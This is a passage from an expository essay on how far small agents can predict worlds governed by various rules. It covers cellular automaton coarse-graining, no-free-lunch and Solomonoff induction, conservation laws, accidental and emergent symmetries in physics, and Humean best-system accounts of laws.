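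Israeli and Goldenfeld also studied a 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik that can imitate every other cellular automaton. One of its coarse-grainings has four symbols that never change and records three kinds of lasting structure. So even if some long-run questions about an automaton are unanswerable, others can be easy without being entirely trivial. However, Albert and Culik left part of their rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it by having cells keep their current state in the unspecified cases, which makes lasting structures more likely.

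They also argue that almost all cellular automata can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough. The rule for large blocks follows from the same short table as the rule for single cells, so it must have many regularities. Their evidence is numerical, and much of it comes from counting automata in which some block never occurs, as in the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0. When they excluded such cases in one test on artificially generated rules, the simplest of those rules could still nearly always be coarse-grained. This makes the argument plausible, but it doesn't show that the large-scale summaries will contain anything an agent wants to know.

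### The 16 failures

Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, or for the 12 rules obtained from these by swapping left with right, live with dead, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 and their variants look random, but rule 154 and its variants settle into regular patterns, so failing to coarse-grain a rule doesn't mean its behaviour is complicated.

The failure arises partly because, in each of these 16 rules, flipping the cell at one end of a neighbourhood always flips the result. For rule 30, that cell is the left-hand one, so you can construct a previous row for any row by choosing the two rightmost cells freely and working out the others one at a time, moving left. Every pattern therefore has a predecessor, so the trick that worked on rule 110 can't work on these rules, whatever the block size. Less trivial coarse-grainings may still exist, since rule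 90, which makes a cell live if exactly one of its neighbours is live, has the same property and coarse-grains to itself.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched much further, covering every coarse-graining from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. There are about 3 × 10^38 two-symbol maps for blocks of seven cells, and testing them one by one would have taken more than 10^27 years. Their program assigned symbols to blocks one at a time and abandoned a whole family of maps as soon as it found a contradiction, so an ordinary laptop could complete the search.

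Song and Grochow found 56 coarse-grainings that smaller searches, with blocks of up to four cells, had missed. All of them appeared with blocks of five or six cells, and blocks of seven added none. By my count of their list, 32 of the 56 lead only to rules 0 and 255, so they depend on a pattern that never occurs. Another 12 lead to rule 204, under which nothing changes, so each block has some feature that lasts forever. Twenty rules still had no coarse-graining to another elementary rule: the original 16, and rules 37, 91, 164 and 218, for which Song and Grochow expect larger blocks to work.

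In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) asked whether a rule can be coarse-grained to any automaton, including those with more than two symbols. They report that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. They call the rules that have none "irreducible", a different meaning from Wolfram's. They claim to have found such rules in the title of their next paper, *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (Dzwinel and Magiera 2015). Song and Grochow cite that paper but still list whether the 16 can be coarse-grained as an open question, and they know of no mathematical method for ruling it out at every block size.

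An agent can make some forecasts even about rule 30. Every row of a given length has the same number of predecessors, so if coin tosses set the cells of the starting row, every later row is exactly as random. In a random row of a million cells, the number of live cells will be within about 1,000 of 500,000 at nearly every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition excludes such forecasts because it requires a summary that is exact for every starting row.

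### The same world can be easy and hard to predict

Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, the digits follow rule 128, and neither affects the other. Predicting the letters can require a long simulation, but predicting a digit is easy because it will be 1 after t steps only if every digit within t places of it is 1 now. Whether this world is predictable therefore depends on the question being asked about it.

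Our physics also allows both kinds of question. Lloyd argues that many physical systems can carry out any computation, and that for infinitely large systems of this sort, no program can always decide whether there is a gap between the lowest energy and the next one. Hash functions are a more familiar example. Computers calculate them while obeying every symmetry and conservation law in the earlier sections. Suppose a machine hashes a secret 256-bit number and switches on a lamp if the first bit of the result is 1. An agent that knows 240 of the bits can easily try all 65,536 possibilities for the rest, but about half of them will switch the lamp on, so the agent can do little better than guess. It can still predict the machine's weight, its temperature and how long the calculation will take.

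The digital currency Bitcoin depends on this combination. Computers around the world compete to find a number whose hash is low enough, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the record. Nobody can predict which number will work, but the network regularly adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. This makes it easy to predict roughly 144 new blocks tomorrow, give or take 25.

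## What is lost in a world of arbitrary computable rules

Rule 30, hash functions and pseudorandom generators are unusual worlds that people picked because they are hard to predict. How well a small agent would do in a world whose rule nobody picked depends on what "arbitrary" means. It could mean a random table, which lists every possible state of the world and gives each one a successor chosen by coin tosses. It could mean a random local rule, where coin tosses decide only the entries of a short rule that every cell applies to its neighbours. Or it could mean a random short program, written by coin tosses so that each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of coming up.

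A small agent can't predict a world governed by a random table unless that world is tiny. A random local rule is easy to learn but can be hard to use for prediction. Worlds generated by random short programs can be predicted well only by an ideal predictor that nobody can build.

### A world of ten cells

Take a ring of ten cells, each live or dead. It has 2^10 = 1,024 states. A table that gives the successor of every state has 1,024 entries of ten bits each, so it takes 10,240 bits to write down. An elementary rule, such as rule 30, takes 8 bits. Other restrictions fall in between:

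| Restriction on the rule | Bits needed to state it |
|---|---|
| None | 10,240 |
| The number of live cells never changes | about 7,470 |
| Every cell follows the same rule, which can involve all ten cells | 1,024 |
| Each cell depends on three cells, which can be anywhere | about 150 |
| Each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours | 80 |
| Each cell depends on itself and its two neighbours, and all follow the same rule | 8 |

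As in Roberts's parameter count, locality removes the most bits, symmetry removes most of the rest, and conservation alone removes few. With 20 cells, the unrestricted table grows to about 21 million bits, while the elementary rule still takes 8. In the ten-cell world, a table filled in by coin tosses has about a 1 in 10^3,080 chance of being one of the 256 elementary rules.

Suppose the world follows a random table. Each new state is equally likely to be any of the 1,024, until the world returns to a state it has already been in. From then on it repeats the same cycle. *Pseudorandomness and Dynamics of Fermat Quotients* (2010) gives the averages for m states as about √(πm/2) steps before the first repeat and about √(πm/8) steps before the world enters its cycle. For 1,024 states these are 40 and 20, so the world typically takes about 20 steps to reach a cycle of about 20 states. The repeat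 comes this early for the same reason that, in a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday.

An observer outside this world could therefore predict it perfectly after about 40 steps, using a list of 20 or so states. But this works only because the world is tiny. With 100 cells, the first repeat would come after about 1.4 × 10^15 steps, or 45 years at a million steps a second, and the observer would have to store a large part of that history, which no agent made of a few of the 100 cells could do.

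### Why past success says nothing about new cases

Until a state repeats, the agent has to predict transitions it has never seen. Suppose it has seen 1,000 of the 1,024 transitions in the ten-cell world. The 24 missing entries contain 240 bits, so 2^240 tables fit what it has seen. For any cell in a missing entry, exactly half of those tables make the cell live. Averaged over the tables, every prediction method is therefore right about that cell half the time.

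This is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version of it. If each case has one of Y possible answers and all ways of assigning answers are equally likely, the expected error rate on unseen cases is (Y − 1)/Y for any method and any set of examples. An agent that has to guess all ten cells at once has 1,024 possible answers, so its expected error rate is 1,023/1,024.

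A method's past success doesn't make its next prediction any more likely to be right. If a method has correctly predicted the last 500 new transitions, the tables that fit this record still split evenly on the next one, so the method has no better prospects than one that has been wrong 500 times. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every world in which a method does well on unseen cases, there is an inverse world in which it does equally badly. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this is a strange view to hold of our own world, because it implies that after 1,000 years of blue skies, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

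The theorem depends on treating all tables as equally likely, which assumes that no case has anything to do with any other. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) draws the more useful lesson that a method succeeds to the extent that it does well on the rules the world is likely to follow. This lesson comes from a related formula, which multiplies how well the method does on each possible rule by the probability of that rule given the data, then adds up the results.

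A very slight bias towards simple rules can be enough. Suppose an agent gives the 256 elementary rules a combined probability of one in a billion and shares the rest among all the tables. If the world does follow an elementary rule, each new transition is 1,024 times likelier under the right rule than under a random table. After four new transitions, the agent favours the right rule by about four to one, and after five by more than 4,000 to one. But Lattimore and Hutter warn that not every bias helps, because all methods still do equally well under some unequal distributions.

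### Random short programs

Giving shorter programs more weight is a natural way to build in such a bias without choosing a particular family of rules. Ray Solomonoff developed a method of prediction from this idea in the 1960s. It gives each program p of length ℓ(p) the weight 2^−ℓ(p), which is its chance of coming up in coin tosses. The weight of a sequence x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

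M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

To predict the next bit, compare M(x0) with M(x1) and choose the larger.

In a deterministic world, if a program of K bits generates the sequence, the method makes at most K mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the new bit rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−K, the weight of the true program, which is never ruled out, so this can happen at most K times.

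*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives Solomonoff's more general result, for worlds that produce each bit with some computable probability μ. The treatise (2011) adds up the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over the whole infinite sequence, and the total is less than

K(μ) ln 2 + a constant

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is below about 693 plus the constant. In such a world even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the extra mistakes grow only as the square root of the number that this informed predictor makes.

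A small agent can't use these guarantees, because nobody can compute M exactly. Similarly, no program can always find the shortest description of a piece of data. A world that runs on a computable rule from a computable starting state can't contain a device that computes M.

Computable versions of Solomonoff induction take extremely long to run. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) studies two that also give less weight to programs with long running times. Jürgen Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time, and the paper reports no known error bounds for it unless the data come from a source like the one it assumes. The paper's own version has error bounds almost as good as Solomonoff's for sources that are quick to compute, but it takes doubly exponential time. Even exponential time is impractical. If the number of steps doubled with each observed bit, 100 bits would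 take about 10^30 steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

Both versions need less computation when the sequence is quick to compute, and Schmidhuber's then takes only polynomial time. But the constant in that polynomial can be about 2 to the power of the program's length, which still makes the search impossible for the pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed.

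The error bound can also be too loose to be useful. The program that generates a deterministic world has to include the initial condition, so for a classical litre of air the bound would allow more than 10^24 mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter add that such a bound does not show when the mistakes will occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) gives a case in which the bound allows a million mistakes, but a bound that takes the first observation into account allows only a small fixed number. The first observation in that case supplies nearly all the missing information, which a small agent's observations rarely do.

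A bias towards short programs doesn't guarantee an interesting world either. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under this bias, some method beats guessing on unseen cases, but they call the result "extremely weak". Their proof uses the rule that outputs 1 in every case. This rule keeps a fixed share of the weight however many cases there are, so an agent that has seen only 1s should keep predicting 1. An agent that relied on this advantage would do well only in a world where nothing changes.

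### Random local rules

In a world with a random local rule, the agent can find the rule quickly. One step of a random ten-cell ring shows about six of the eight entries in an elementary rule's table, and a few more steps usually show the rest.

Knowing the table isn't enough to tell how the world behaves in the long run. In *One-dimensional cellular automata with random rules*, Gravner and Liu (2019) studied rings of cells with many possible states and randomly chosen rules. They proved that the longest cycle typically grows as the square root of the number of arrangements of the ring, as it does when each arrangement's successor is chosen at random. Their proof covers only rings no larger than the neighbourhood, where each cell's next state depends on the entire ring and so locality has no effect. Based on simulations, they conjecture the same result for larger rings.

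For example, if each cell has ten states and the rule depends on two cells, the rule has only 100 entries. But a ring of six cells has a million arrangements, so the longest cycle should be on the order of 1,000 steps. An agent can write the rule on a page and still have no quick way to predict the ring's arrangement after 700 steps.

### Removing sameness over time or place

Even a random table stays the same from step to step, which helps the agent. If the ten-cell world instead used a new elementary rule at every step, chosen by coin tosses, nothing the agent learned at one step would help it predict the next. Wigner's invariance excludes this case.

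If the rule lasts 1,000 steps on average, the agent can learn it in a few steps and use it for the rest. A random table would need to last far longer, because the agent has to learn each of its 1,024 entries separately. Learning therefore seems to require a law that stays the same for some time, but that time can be shorter if the law is simpler.

An agent could more easily do without rules that are the same everywhere. If each cell has its own permanent rule, the rules of an elementary world with a trillion cells take 8 trillion bits to describe instead of 8. An agent could still learn the rules of the patch around it and live there. But it would know nothing about other patches, and if it moved to one or tried to build a copy of itself there, the parts would work differently.

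Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how seeing only one region can mislead a learner. The learner has to label the 16 four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and the right label is always the first digit. If it sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With eight strings chosen at random, the learner would probably find the right rule. Small agents nearly always see just one region, but if the law is the same everywhere, they can still get a fair sample of it there, even when the region is unlike the rest of the world.

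### Removing locality

Flipping one cell in a world with a random table changes the next values of about half of all the cells. In a world of a trillion cells, that is half a trillion after one step, compared with at most three under an elementary rule.

Roberts describes the same problem in physical terms. In a theory without locality or any limit on which components interact, a disturbance to one component immediately affects the whole system, so the system returns to equilibrium equally fast whatever its size. Experimenters have no special quantities to measure or follow, and Roberts concludes that in such systems "nothing happens". He allows that some statistics of the whole system can change in interesting ways, but no practical experiment could measure them.

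An agent also needs a memory, a part of the world that keeps its contents while other parts change. Of all the possible tables for the ten-cell world, 1 in 2^4,096 always preserves the contents of four particular cells. A local rule doesn't guarantee a memory either, but it can protect one from distant changes. If each cell depends only on its immediate neighbours, a change more than 100 cells away can't affect the memory within 100 steps.

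Prediction by small agents seems to require that each part of the world depends on only a few others, but it may not require space itself. If each cell depended on three cells anywhere in the world, as a component in a computer can be wired to distant components, a disturbance could reach a trillion cells in about 25 steps, because 3^25 is nearly a trillion. But a suitable arrangement of wires could still keep a memory separate from the rest. Roberts similarly suggests, in what he calls the most speculative version of his argument, that sparsity is a precondition for local observers.

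### Removing conservation

Even among local rules, conservation is rare. Fukś's *Second order additive invariants in elementary cellular automata* lists the five of the 256 elementary rules that keep the number of live cells constant. Under rule 204, nothing changes. Rules 170 and 240 shift the whole row one cell to the left or right at each step. Only rule 184, the traffic model, and its mirror image, rule 226, have nontrivial dynamics.

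The share falls quickly as rules look at more cells. Fukś and Sullivan (2007), in *Enumeration of number-conserving cellular automata rules with two inputs*, report the counts for cells that are either live or dead:

| Cells the rule looks at | All rules | Rules that conserve live cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 22 |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 428 |

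The share also falls as cells get more states. Let each cell hold a number from 0 to q − 1, and let its next value f(x, y) depend on two cells. The rule conserves the total only if

f(x, y) = x + f(0, y) − f(0, x)

Once you have chosen the values of f(0, y), this formula determines all the others. Since f(0, 0) must be 0, at most q^(q−1) of the q^(q²) possible rules can conserve the total. For ten states, that is at most 10^9 out of 10^100, and the exact number is 53,578. Fukś and Sullivan derive the exact number for every q and prove that the share of rules that conserve the total tends to zero as q increases.

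Their proof covers only rules with two inputs, but the numbers for three inputs are similarly small. In *Number-conserving cellular automaton rules*, Boccara and Fukś found that 144 of the 7.6 trillion three-input rules for cells with three states are conserving. These fall into 48 essentially different kinds, 18 of which eventually stop changing anything.

Counting live cells misses other conserved quantities. Of the 88 essentially different elementary rules, Fukś lists another 11 that conserve the number of some pair of neighbouring states. Ten of these conserve the number of places where a live cell has a dead cell on its right. Under rule 43, for example, the boundaries between live and dead stretches move exactly like the cars of rule 184, so an agent that tracked boundaries instead of cells would find the traffic model. Random tables have conserved quantities too. The ten-cell world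 has about four cycles on average, and the cycle it is heading for never changes, but an agent would need the entire state and most of the table to identify that cycle.

A conserved quantity is most useful in a local world. *One-dimensional number-conserving cellular automata* (Redeker, 2020) shows why by dividing a row of cells into a left and a right side. Because the rule is local, the left side's gain can't depend on anything far to the right, and the right side's loss can't depend on anything far to the left. Conservation makes the gain equal the loss, so both depend only on the cells near the boundary. An agent can therefore keep track of the number of live cells in a region by watching its edges. Without locality, a live cell could vanish from the region and reappear far away without crossing the edges, and the total would still be conserved.

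In Rule 184, an agent can predict the long-run flow of traffic without tracking each car, because the flow depends only on the density of cars, ρ, which never changes. The flow is ρ if less than half the road is full and 1 − ρ otherwise. On a road that is 30 per cent full, every car ends up moving at every step, while at 70 per cent an average of three cars in seven move. The flow takes longest to settle when the road is exactly half full, because small jams and gaps travel in opposite directions and take a long time to cancel out.

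### Removing the separation of scales

Averages can have no predictive value even in a world whose rules are local, uniform and easy to compute. Under Rule 90, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. After 1,024 steps, a cell's state depends only on the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. After 1,023 steps, it depends on 1,024 starting cells, and changing any one of them flips it.

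If an agent reads each cell of a random starting row correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, its forecast for step 1,024 will be right 99.8 per cent of the time, but its forecast for step 1,023 will be right only about 56 per cent of the time. Knowing what fraction of the starting cells were live would barely improve either forecast.

An agent in a world like this can't start with rough measurements and improve them later, as astronomers did with the planets, because it needs the finest details from the beginning. Losing the separation of scales still leaves a few useful forecasts, such as the one for step 1,024. But an agent made of many cells also needs its own parts to behave predictably when small details change, and it is hard to see how it could last in a world where they never did.

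### The Game of Life

In Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The rule is local and the same at every time and place, but it doesn't conserve the number of live cells. A five-cell pattern called the R-pentomino changes for 1,103 steps before settling down with 116 live cells. The game is also irreversible. An empty board and a board with one live cell both lead to an empty board, so nobody can tell from the result which of them came before it.

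Even so, the game has patterns that last. A two-by-two block never changes if nothing touches it, so it can store one bit. A glider travels across the board without falling apart, so it can carry a signal. These patterns persist because of the particular rule, not because a general law protects them, and people had to discover them one at a time.

Irreversibility can even help an agent make long-range forecasts. Random starting boards usually settle into scattered blocks, other small stable patterns and simple oscillators, with about three per cent of the cells live. An agent can predict this density without knowing the starting board, because many different starts lead to similar results.

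People have used gliders and stable patterns to build logic gates and complete computers in the Game of Life. In 2010, Andrew Wade built Gemini, a pattern that takes nearly 34 million steps to copy itself elsewhere on the board and erase the original. A computer in the Game of Life could run any prediction program, so an agent there is possible in principle. Agents therefore do not require conservation of live cells or reversibility, although conservation makes prediction much easier where it exists.

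Such an agent would be fragile, because a single stray glider can wreck most large machines. Some small patterns are tougher. The seven-cell "eater", for example, can destroy an approaching glider and return to its original shape within a few steps. But a large machine would need a lot of such protection or a nearly empty region around it, so its survival would depend on the initial condition as well as the rule.

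The Game of Life is also far from a typical local rule. Conway chose it after trying many others. A rule for a cell and its eight neighbours has 512 entries. Setting each entry by a coin toss would make about 256 live, give or take 11, but Conway's rule makes only 140 live. Its result also depends only on the state of the central cell and how many neighbours are live, not on where they are. If dead cells came to life with two live neighbours instead of three, most small patterns would keep growing until they filled the board.

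## Do symmetries come from deeper physics or from how laws are written?

The Game of Life has a symmetric rule because Conway chose one, but as far as anyone knows, nobody chose the laws of physics, so their symmetries need another explanation. Some physicists argue that the deepest laws may have few symmetries, and that more symmetric laws emerge at low energies and large scales. Some philosophers argue that a law is a summary of what happens, and that people write symmetric summaries because those are the ones they can use.

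### Accidental symmetries

A marble rolls without friction near the bottom of a smooth bowl that isn't round but looks the same after a quarter turn. The bowl's height at position (x, y) can be written as a sum of powers of x and y. Up to third order, the only combination unchanged by a quarter turn is x² + y², which is also unchanged by any other rotation. The squarish shape first appears in fourth-order terms such as x⁴ + y⁴. At one per cent of the distance to the rim, these are typically about 10,000 times smaller than the second-order terms, so the marble's angular momentum stays very nearly constant. Physicists call a symmetry accidental if it holds only because the simplest terms allowed by other principles happen to have it.

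Baryon number is the best-known example in particle physics. Protons and neutrons each count as 1, their antiparticles as −1, and electrons and light as 0. No experiment has seen the total change. Witten (2017) recounts in *Symmetry and Emergence* that physicists widely assumed that baryon number conservation was fundamental, until the Standard Model gave them reason to think it is an accidental result of gauge symmetry.

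A gauge symmetry is a freedom in how people describe a system. For example, raising the electrical potential by 100 volts everywhere changes the numbers in the description but not the result of any measurement. The Standard Model allows adjustments of this kind that differ from place to place. These adjustments must not affect any measurement either, which rules out most conceivable interactions. The simplest interactions that remain cannot change the baryon number.

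More complicated terms can. Each term has a "dimension", which plays the part of the powers in the bowl. A term of dimension 4 + n has effects at energy E that are smaller by a factor of about (E/M)^n, where M is some very high energy. The first term that changes the number of leptons (electrons, neutrinos and their relatives) has dimension five, and gives neutrinos a mass of about

m ≈ v²/M

where v, the strength of the Higgs field, is about 174 GeV. (One GeV is slightly more than the energy in the mass of a proton.) The heaviest neutrino has a mass of at least 5 × 10^-11 GeV, which puts M at around 6 × 10^14 GeV. Witten gives roughly 10^15, about 70 billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider.

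The first term that changes the baryon number has dimension six. If M is the same, its relative strength inside a proton is only about 10^-30, so protons should decay, but extremely rarely. Experiments show that they last at least about 10^34 years on average. The litre of air contains 3.6 × 10^23 protons, so we should expect at most one to decay in 28 billion years, and an agent that treats their number as fixed will never notice the error.

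Nobody has seen a proton decay, and the predicted lifetime is imprecise because it grows as the fourth power of M. But the same reasoning has worked for strangeness, which the electromagnetic and strong forces conserve and the weak force changes through a term of dimension six. In that case M is only about 80 GeV, the mass of the W boson, so physicists could observe the violation in the 1950s. Neutrinos also change from one type into another, which violates the separate conservation of each type of lepton.

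Witten points out one symmetry that gauge symmetry doesn't explain. The strong force works the same way when left and right are swapped, although a dimension-four term could have broken this symmetry. That term's coefficient is almost exactly zero, and the proposed explanation requires a new particle, the axion, which nobody has found.

### Relativity from random laws

Accidental symmetries depend on gauge symmetry and relativity, which also need explaining. Since the 1980s, Holger Bech Nielsen and his collaborators have tried to derive such principles in a programme called random dynamics. They suppose that the fundamental laws are so complicated that we might as well treat them as drawn at random from a very large class. In *Derivation of Lorentz Invariance and Three Space Dimensions in Generic Field Theory*, Froggatt and Nielsen imagine a "poor physicist" who can reach only energies far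 below the fundamental scale. This physicist can detect only the lowest-order terms of the law, just as only the lowest-order terms matter for the marble in the bowl.

For particles of matter, Froggatt and Nielsen argue that the cheapest excitations lie near a momentum at which two energy levels meet. All other levels are too far away to matter, so a two-by-two matrix describes the particle. Quantum mechanics requires the matrix to be Hermitian, which leaves it with four real numbers, a, b₁, b₂ and b₃, and its two energies are

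E = a ± √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

Where the levels meet, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are zero. Close by, each grows in proportion to some combination of the components of momentum. With suitable coordinates, the energies become

E = ± c √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

This is how energy depends on momentum for a massless particle in relativity, with the same speed c in every direction. Only three combinations of the momentum components appear, however many dimensions the underlying theory has, so the particle can move in only three dimensions. Froggatt and Nielsen think this prediction may be more significant than the emergence of relativity. A similar argument with three-by-three matrices gives essentially Maxwell's equations for light.

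In real crystals of tantalum arsenide, some electrons also obey this kind of equation near points where two energy levels meet, with a top speed roughly a thousandth that of light. That top speed depends on the material and on the particular meeting point. The derivation has the same weakness, because it works for one kind of particle at a time and so allows each kind a different top speed. In a later paper, *Derivation of Poincare Invariance from general quantum field theory*, Froggatt and Nielsen admit that light and each kind of matter particle still end up with separate measures of distance and time. In our world, electrons and light have the same top speed to better than one part in ten billion, and we would have no reason to expect that if the laws were random.

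Froggatt and Nielsen assume quantum mechanics, an absolute time, a law that never changes and functions smooth enough to approximate by their lowest-order terms. The earlier paper also assumes that momentum is very nearly conserved. Their statement that "in reality, we have assumed close to nothing" therefore understates their assumptions. Their argument doesn't apply to a random table like those in the previous section, because such a table has no lowest-order terms. They do show that many smooth quantum laws would look relativistic to a poor physicist, which is still surprising. *Could random dynamics derive quantum mechanics via the weak value?* (2025) is about removing one of the programme's largest assumptions, quantum mechanics.

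Gauge symmetries might emerge too, but *Gauge non-invariance as tests of emergent gauge symmetry* (2010) reports that no complete model existed in which the Standard Model's gauge symmetries emerge. One obstacle is a theorem by Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten, which appears to imply that the particles carrying the Standard Model's forces can't emerge from a theory that already obeys relativity, so relativity would have to emerge along with them.

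### Why gravity may rule out exact global symmetries

Conservation of baryon number corresponds to a global symmetry, which acts on particles the same way everywhere. Witten describes global symmetry as a property of a system and gauge symmetry as generally a property of the system's description. Some theories have two equivalent descriptions with different gauge symmetries.

Thought experiments about black holes suggest that no global symmetry is exact. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes evaporate. Their radiation carries no record of how many protons and neutrons fell in, so baryon number isn't conserved when a black hole made of ordinary matter evaporates. Electric charge is still conserved, because a charged black hole has an electric field that lets a distant observer measure its total charge.

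Delgado, Englert and colleagues (2026), in *Gauge It or Break It*, give a stricter version that counts states. Suppose an exact global symmetry gives each black hole a charge that can be any whole number and that nobody outside can detect. Suppose also that a black hole evaporates to a radius of X Planck lengths, the size at which Hawking's calculation stops being reliable. Its entropy is then about πX², so it has at most e^(πX²) distinguishable states, or about 290,000 if X is 2. But black holes with millions of different charges could shrink to this size, and each charge would need at least one state of its own.

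The argument can't exclude a finite symmetry, such as one whose charge is only ever odd or even, because two charges need only two states. Harlow and Ooguri (2018), in *Constraints on symmetry from holography*, close this gap within AdS/CFT, a proposed equivalence between a theory with gravity in a certain kind of curved space and a theory without gravity on that space's boundary. They argue by contradiction:

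1. Suppose the interior has a global symmetry. The boundary theory then has it too.
2. Divide the boundary into small patches. Harlow and Ooguri assume that applying the symmetry to each patch separately amounts to applying it to the whole boundary.
3. An operation on a small patch affects only a shallow region of the interior next to it. If the patches are small enough, none of the operations reaches the centre.
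4. The symmetry therefore can't change anything at the centre. But a global symmetry has to change charged objects wherever they are.

The contradiction does not arise for an electrically charged object, because its field extends to the boundary, where an operation on one of the patches can detect it.

*TASI Lectures* (2023) calls this argument the state of the art and reports that its conclusion is widely expected to hold for any realistic theory of quantum gravity. *A violation of global symmetries from replica wormholes* (2020) describes how Daniel Harlow and Edgar Shaghoulian extended the argument to more general evaporating black holes. But our universe doesn't have the kind of boundary that AdS/CFT requires. Delgado and colleagues also point out that most of the steps would work without gravity, even though free particles in the same curved space can then have global symmetries. In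 that case the second step fails, because the boundary theory isn't properly local. The result therefore depends on the assumption that symmetries of a properly local boundary theory always work patch by patch. Physicists have good evidence for this assumption but haven't proved it from the standard axioms.

Even if the result is right, it hardly affects small agents. It doesn't rule out symmetry under rotations or shifts in place and time, because in general relativity these belong to the freedom to relabel places and times, which is a gauge symmetry. Energy, momentum and electric charge can therefore still be conserved. The result also allows approximate global symmetries, and Harlow and Ooguri give no lower limit on how small the violations can be.

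Witten notes that this pattern resembles one in materials, where emergent global symmetries are always approximate but emergent gauge symmetries can be exact. He suggests that spacetime and everything in it may have emerged from something deeper. The pattern is only weak evidence for this, because the Standard Model's gauge symmetries would produce approximate global symmetries even if the gauge symmetries were not emergent.

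### What these derivations assume

| Derivation | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental symmetries | Quantum theory, relativity, locality, gauge symmetry, the list of particles, a very high M | Baryon and lepton numbers hardly ever change |
| Froggatt and Nielsen | Quantum theory, a law that never changes, smoothness, low energies | Relativity and three dimensions, separately for each kind of particle |
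| Harlow and Ooguri | AdS/CFT, a local boundary theory whose symmetries work patch by patch | No exact global symmetries |

All of these arguments assume quantum theory, so none of them starts from arbitrary laws. The first and last also assume locality, which is as important to a small agent as symmetry. Roberts notes that universality can explain why only a few components interact at a time, but not why those components are close together in space.

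The derivations do reduce the number of facts that need separate explanations. If baryon number is accidental, for example, the stability of matter follows from gauge symmetry and the list of particles. The derivations also explain why an agent restricted to low energies finds the world more symmetric than it is, much as the renormalisation group explains why magnets made of different atoms behave alike.

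### Lewis's best system

In the philosopher David Lewis's best-system account, the world is fundamentally a collection of particular facts about what happens where and when. People could organise these facts into many sets of axioms. Some sets are simpler, and some are stronger, meaning that they imply more of the facts. The laws of nature are the regularities that follow from the set that best balances simplicity and strength.

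Suppose a world of 1,000 cells follows rule 30 for 1,000 steps. A complete list of its history is as strong as possible but takes a million bits. "Every cell is either live or dead" is very simple but gives almost no information. The rule and the first row together take just over 1,000 bits and imply the rest of the history, so on Lewis's view rule 30 is a law of this world, though nothing forces the cells to follow it. Philosophers who think this way are called Humeans, after David Hume. Dewar and Weatherall (2026) list among the usual Humean tenets that laws don't govern, and that two worlds with the same particular facts have the same laws.

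The physicist Ernst Mach had already described science as an economical way of recording facts. Chibbaro and Vulpiani object that this idea removes all objectivity from laws, and they quote Max Born's remark that the best way to economise on thinking would be to stop thinking. The objection is weaker against Lewis, because the number of bits a summary saves is objective once people agree on a language. He ruled out languages with words like "grue" by requiring the axioms to refer only to natural properties.

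His standards seem to count some initial conditions as laws. If the first row of the rule 30 world has a single live cell, about ten bits specify its position. Adding them to the rule makes the description only slightly less simple, and together they imply the entire history. Hicks (2016), in *Dynamic Humeanism*, complains that Humean accounts fail to separate laws from initial conditions, although scientists rely on the distinction all the time.

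### Summaries for limited agents

Several philosophers have replaced Lewis's standards with ones that suit limited agents. Dorst (2017), in *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, argues that the best system should be the one most useful for prediction by creatures like us, and that balancing simplicity against strength is a mistake. Jaag and Loew (2018), in *Making best systems best for us*, propose that laws organise information in the way most useful to such creatures. Hicks requires laws to be accessible to experiment.

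These standards favour symmetric laws because such laws let an agent that sees only a small part of the world use what it learns there everywhere else.

They also explain why people separate laws from initial conditions. An agent that can measure only its surroundings needs a rule that takes the local state as an input. Such a rule is also easier to test, because experimenters can prepare many small systems in different starting states, whereas the universe began only once. Hicks argues that laws people can test in this way tend to be dynamical laws.

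Jaag and Loew use the same idea to explain why laws cover situations that never occur, which would be odd if laws only summarised actual events. An engineer doesn't know in advance which loads a bridge will carry, so a rule that covers every load, including those the bridge will never carry, is more useful.

*Symmetries as Humean metalaws* extends the account to Wigner's three levels by treating symmetries as summaries of patterns in the laws, just as laws are summaries of patterns in events.

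### Why a good summary exists at all

These accounts explain why we would choose one summary over another, but not why any good summary exists. In a world of 100 cells with a random table, recording a history of a million steps takes 100 million bits, and almost certainly no summary is noticeably shorter. If such a world could have inhabitants, they wouldn't find symmetric laws even if they wanted them as much as we do.

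A Humean can reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere, and that someone who thinks laws govern events still has to say why the governing law is short, local and symmetric instead of a random table. A governing law does seem to explain why a pattern continues. If every history of the 1,000 cells were equally likely, the chance that the next row would obey rule 30 would be one in 2^1,000. Humeans answer that we have no reason to treat all histories as equally likely, and they are right that this assumption would make learning impossible. Neither view has an advantage here, because both start from unexplained order, either a simple law or an orderly history.

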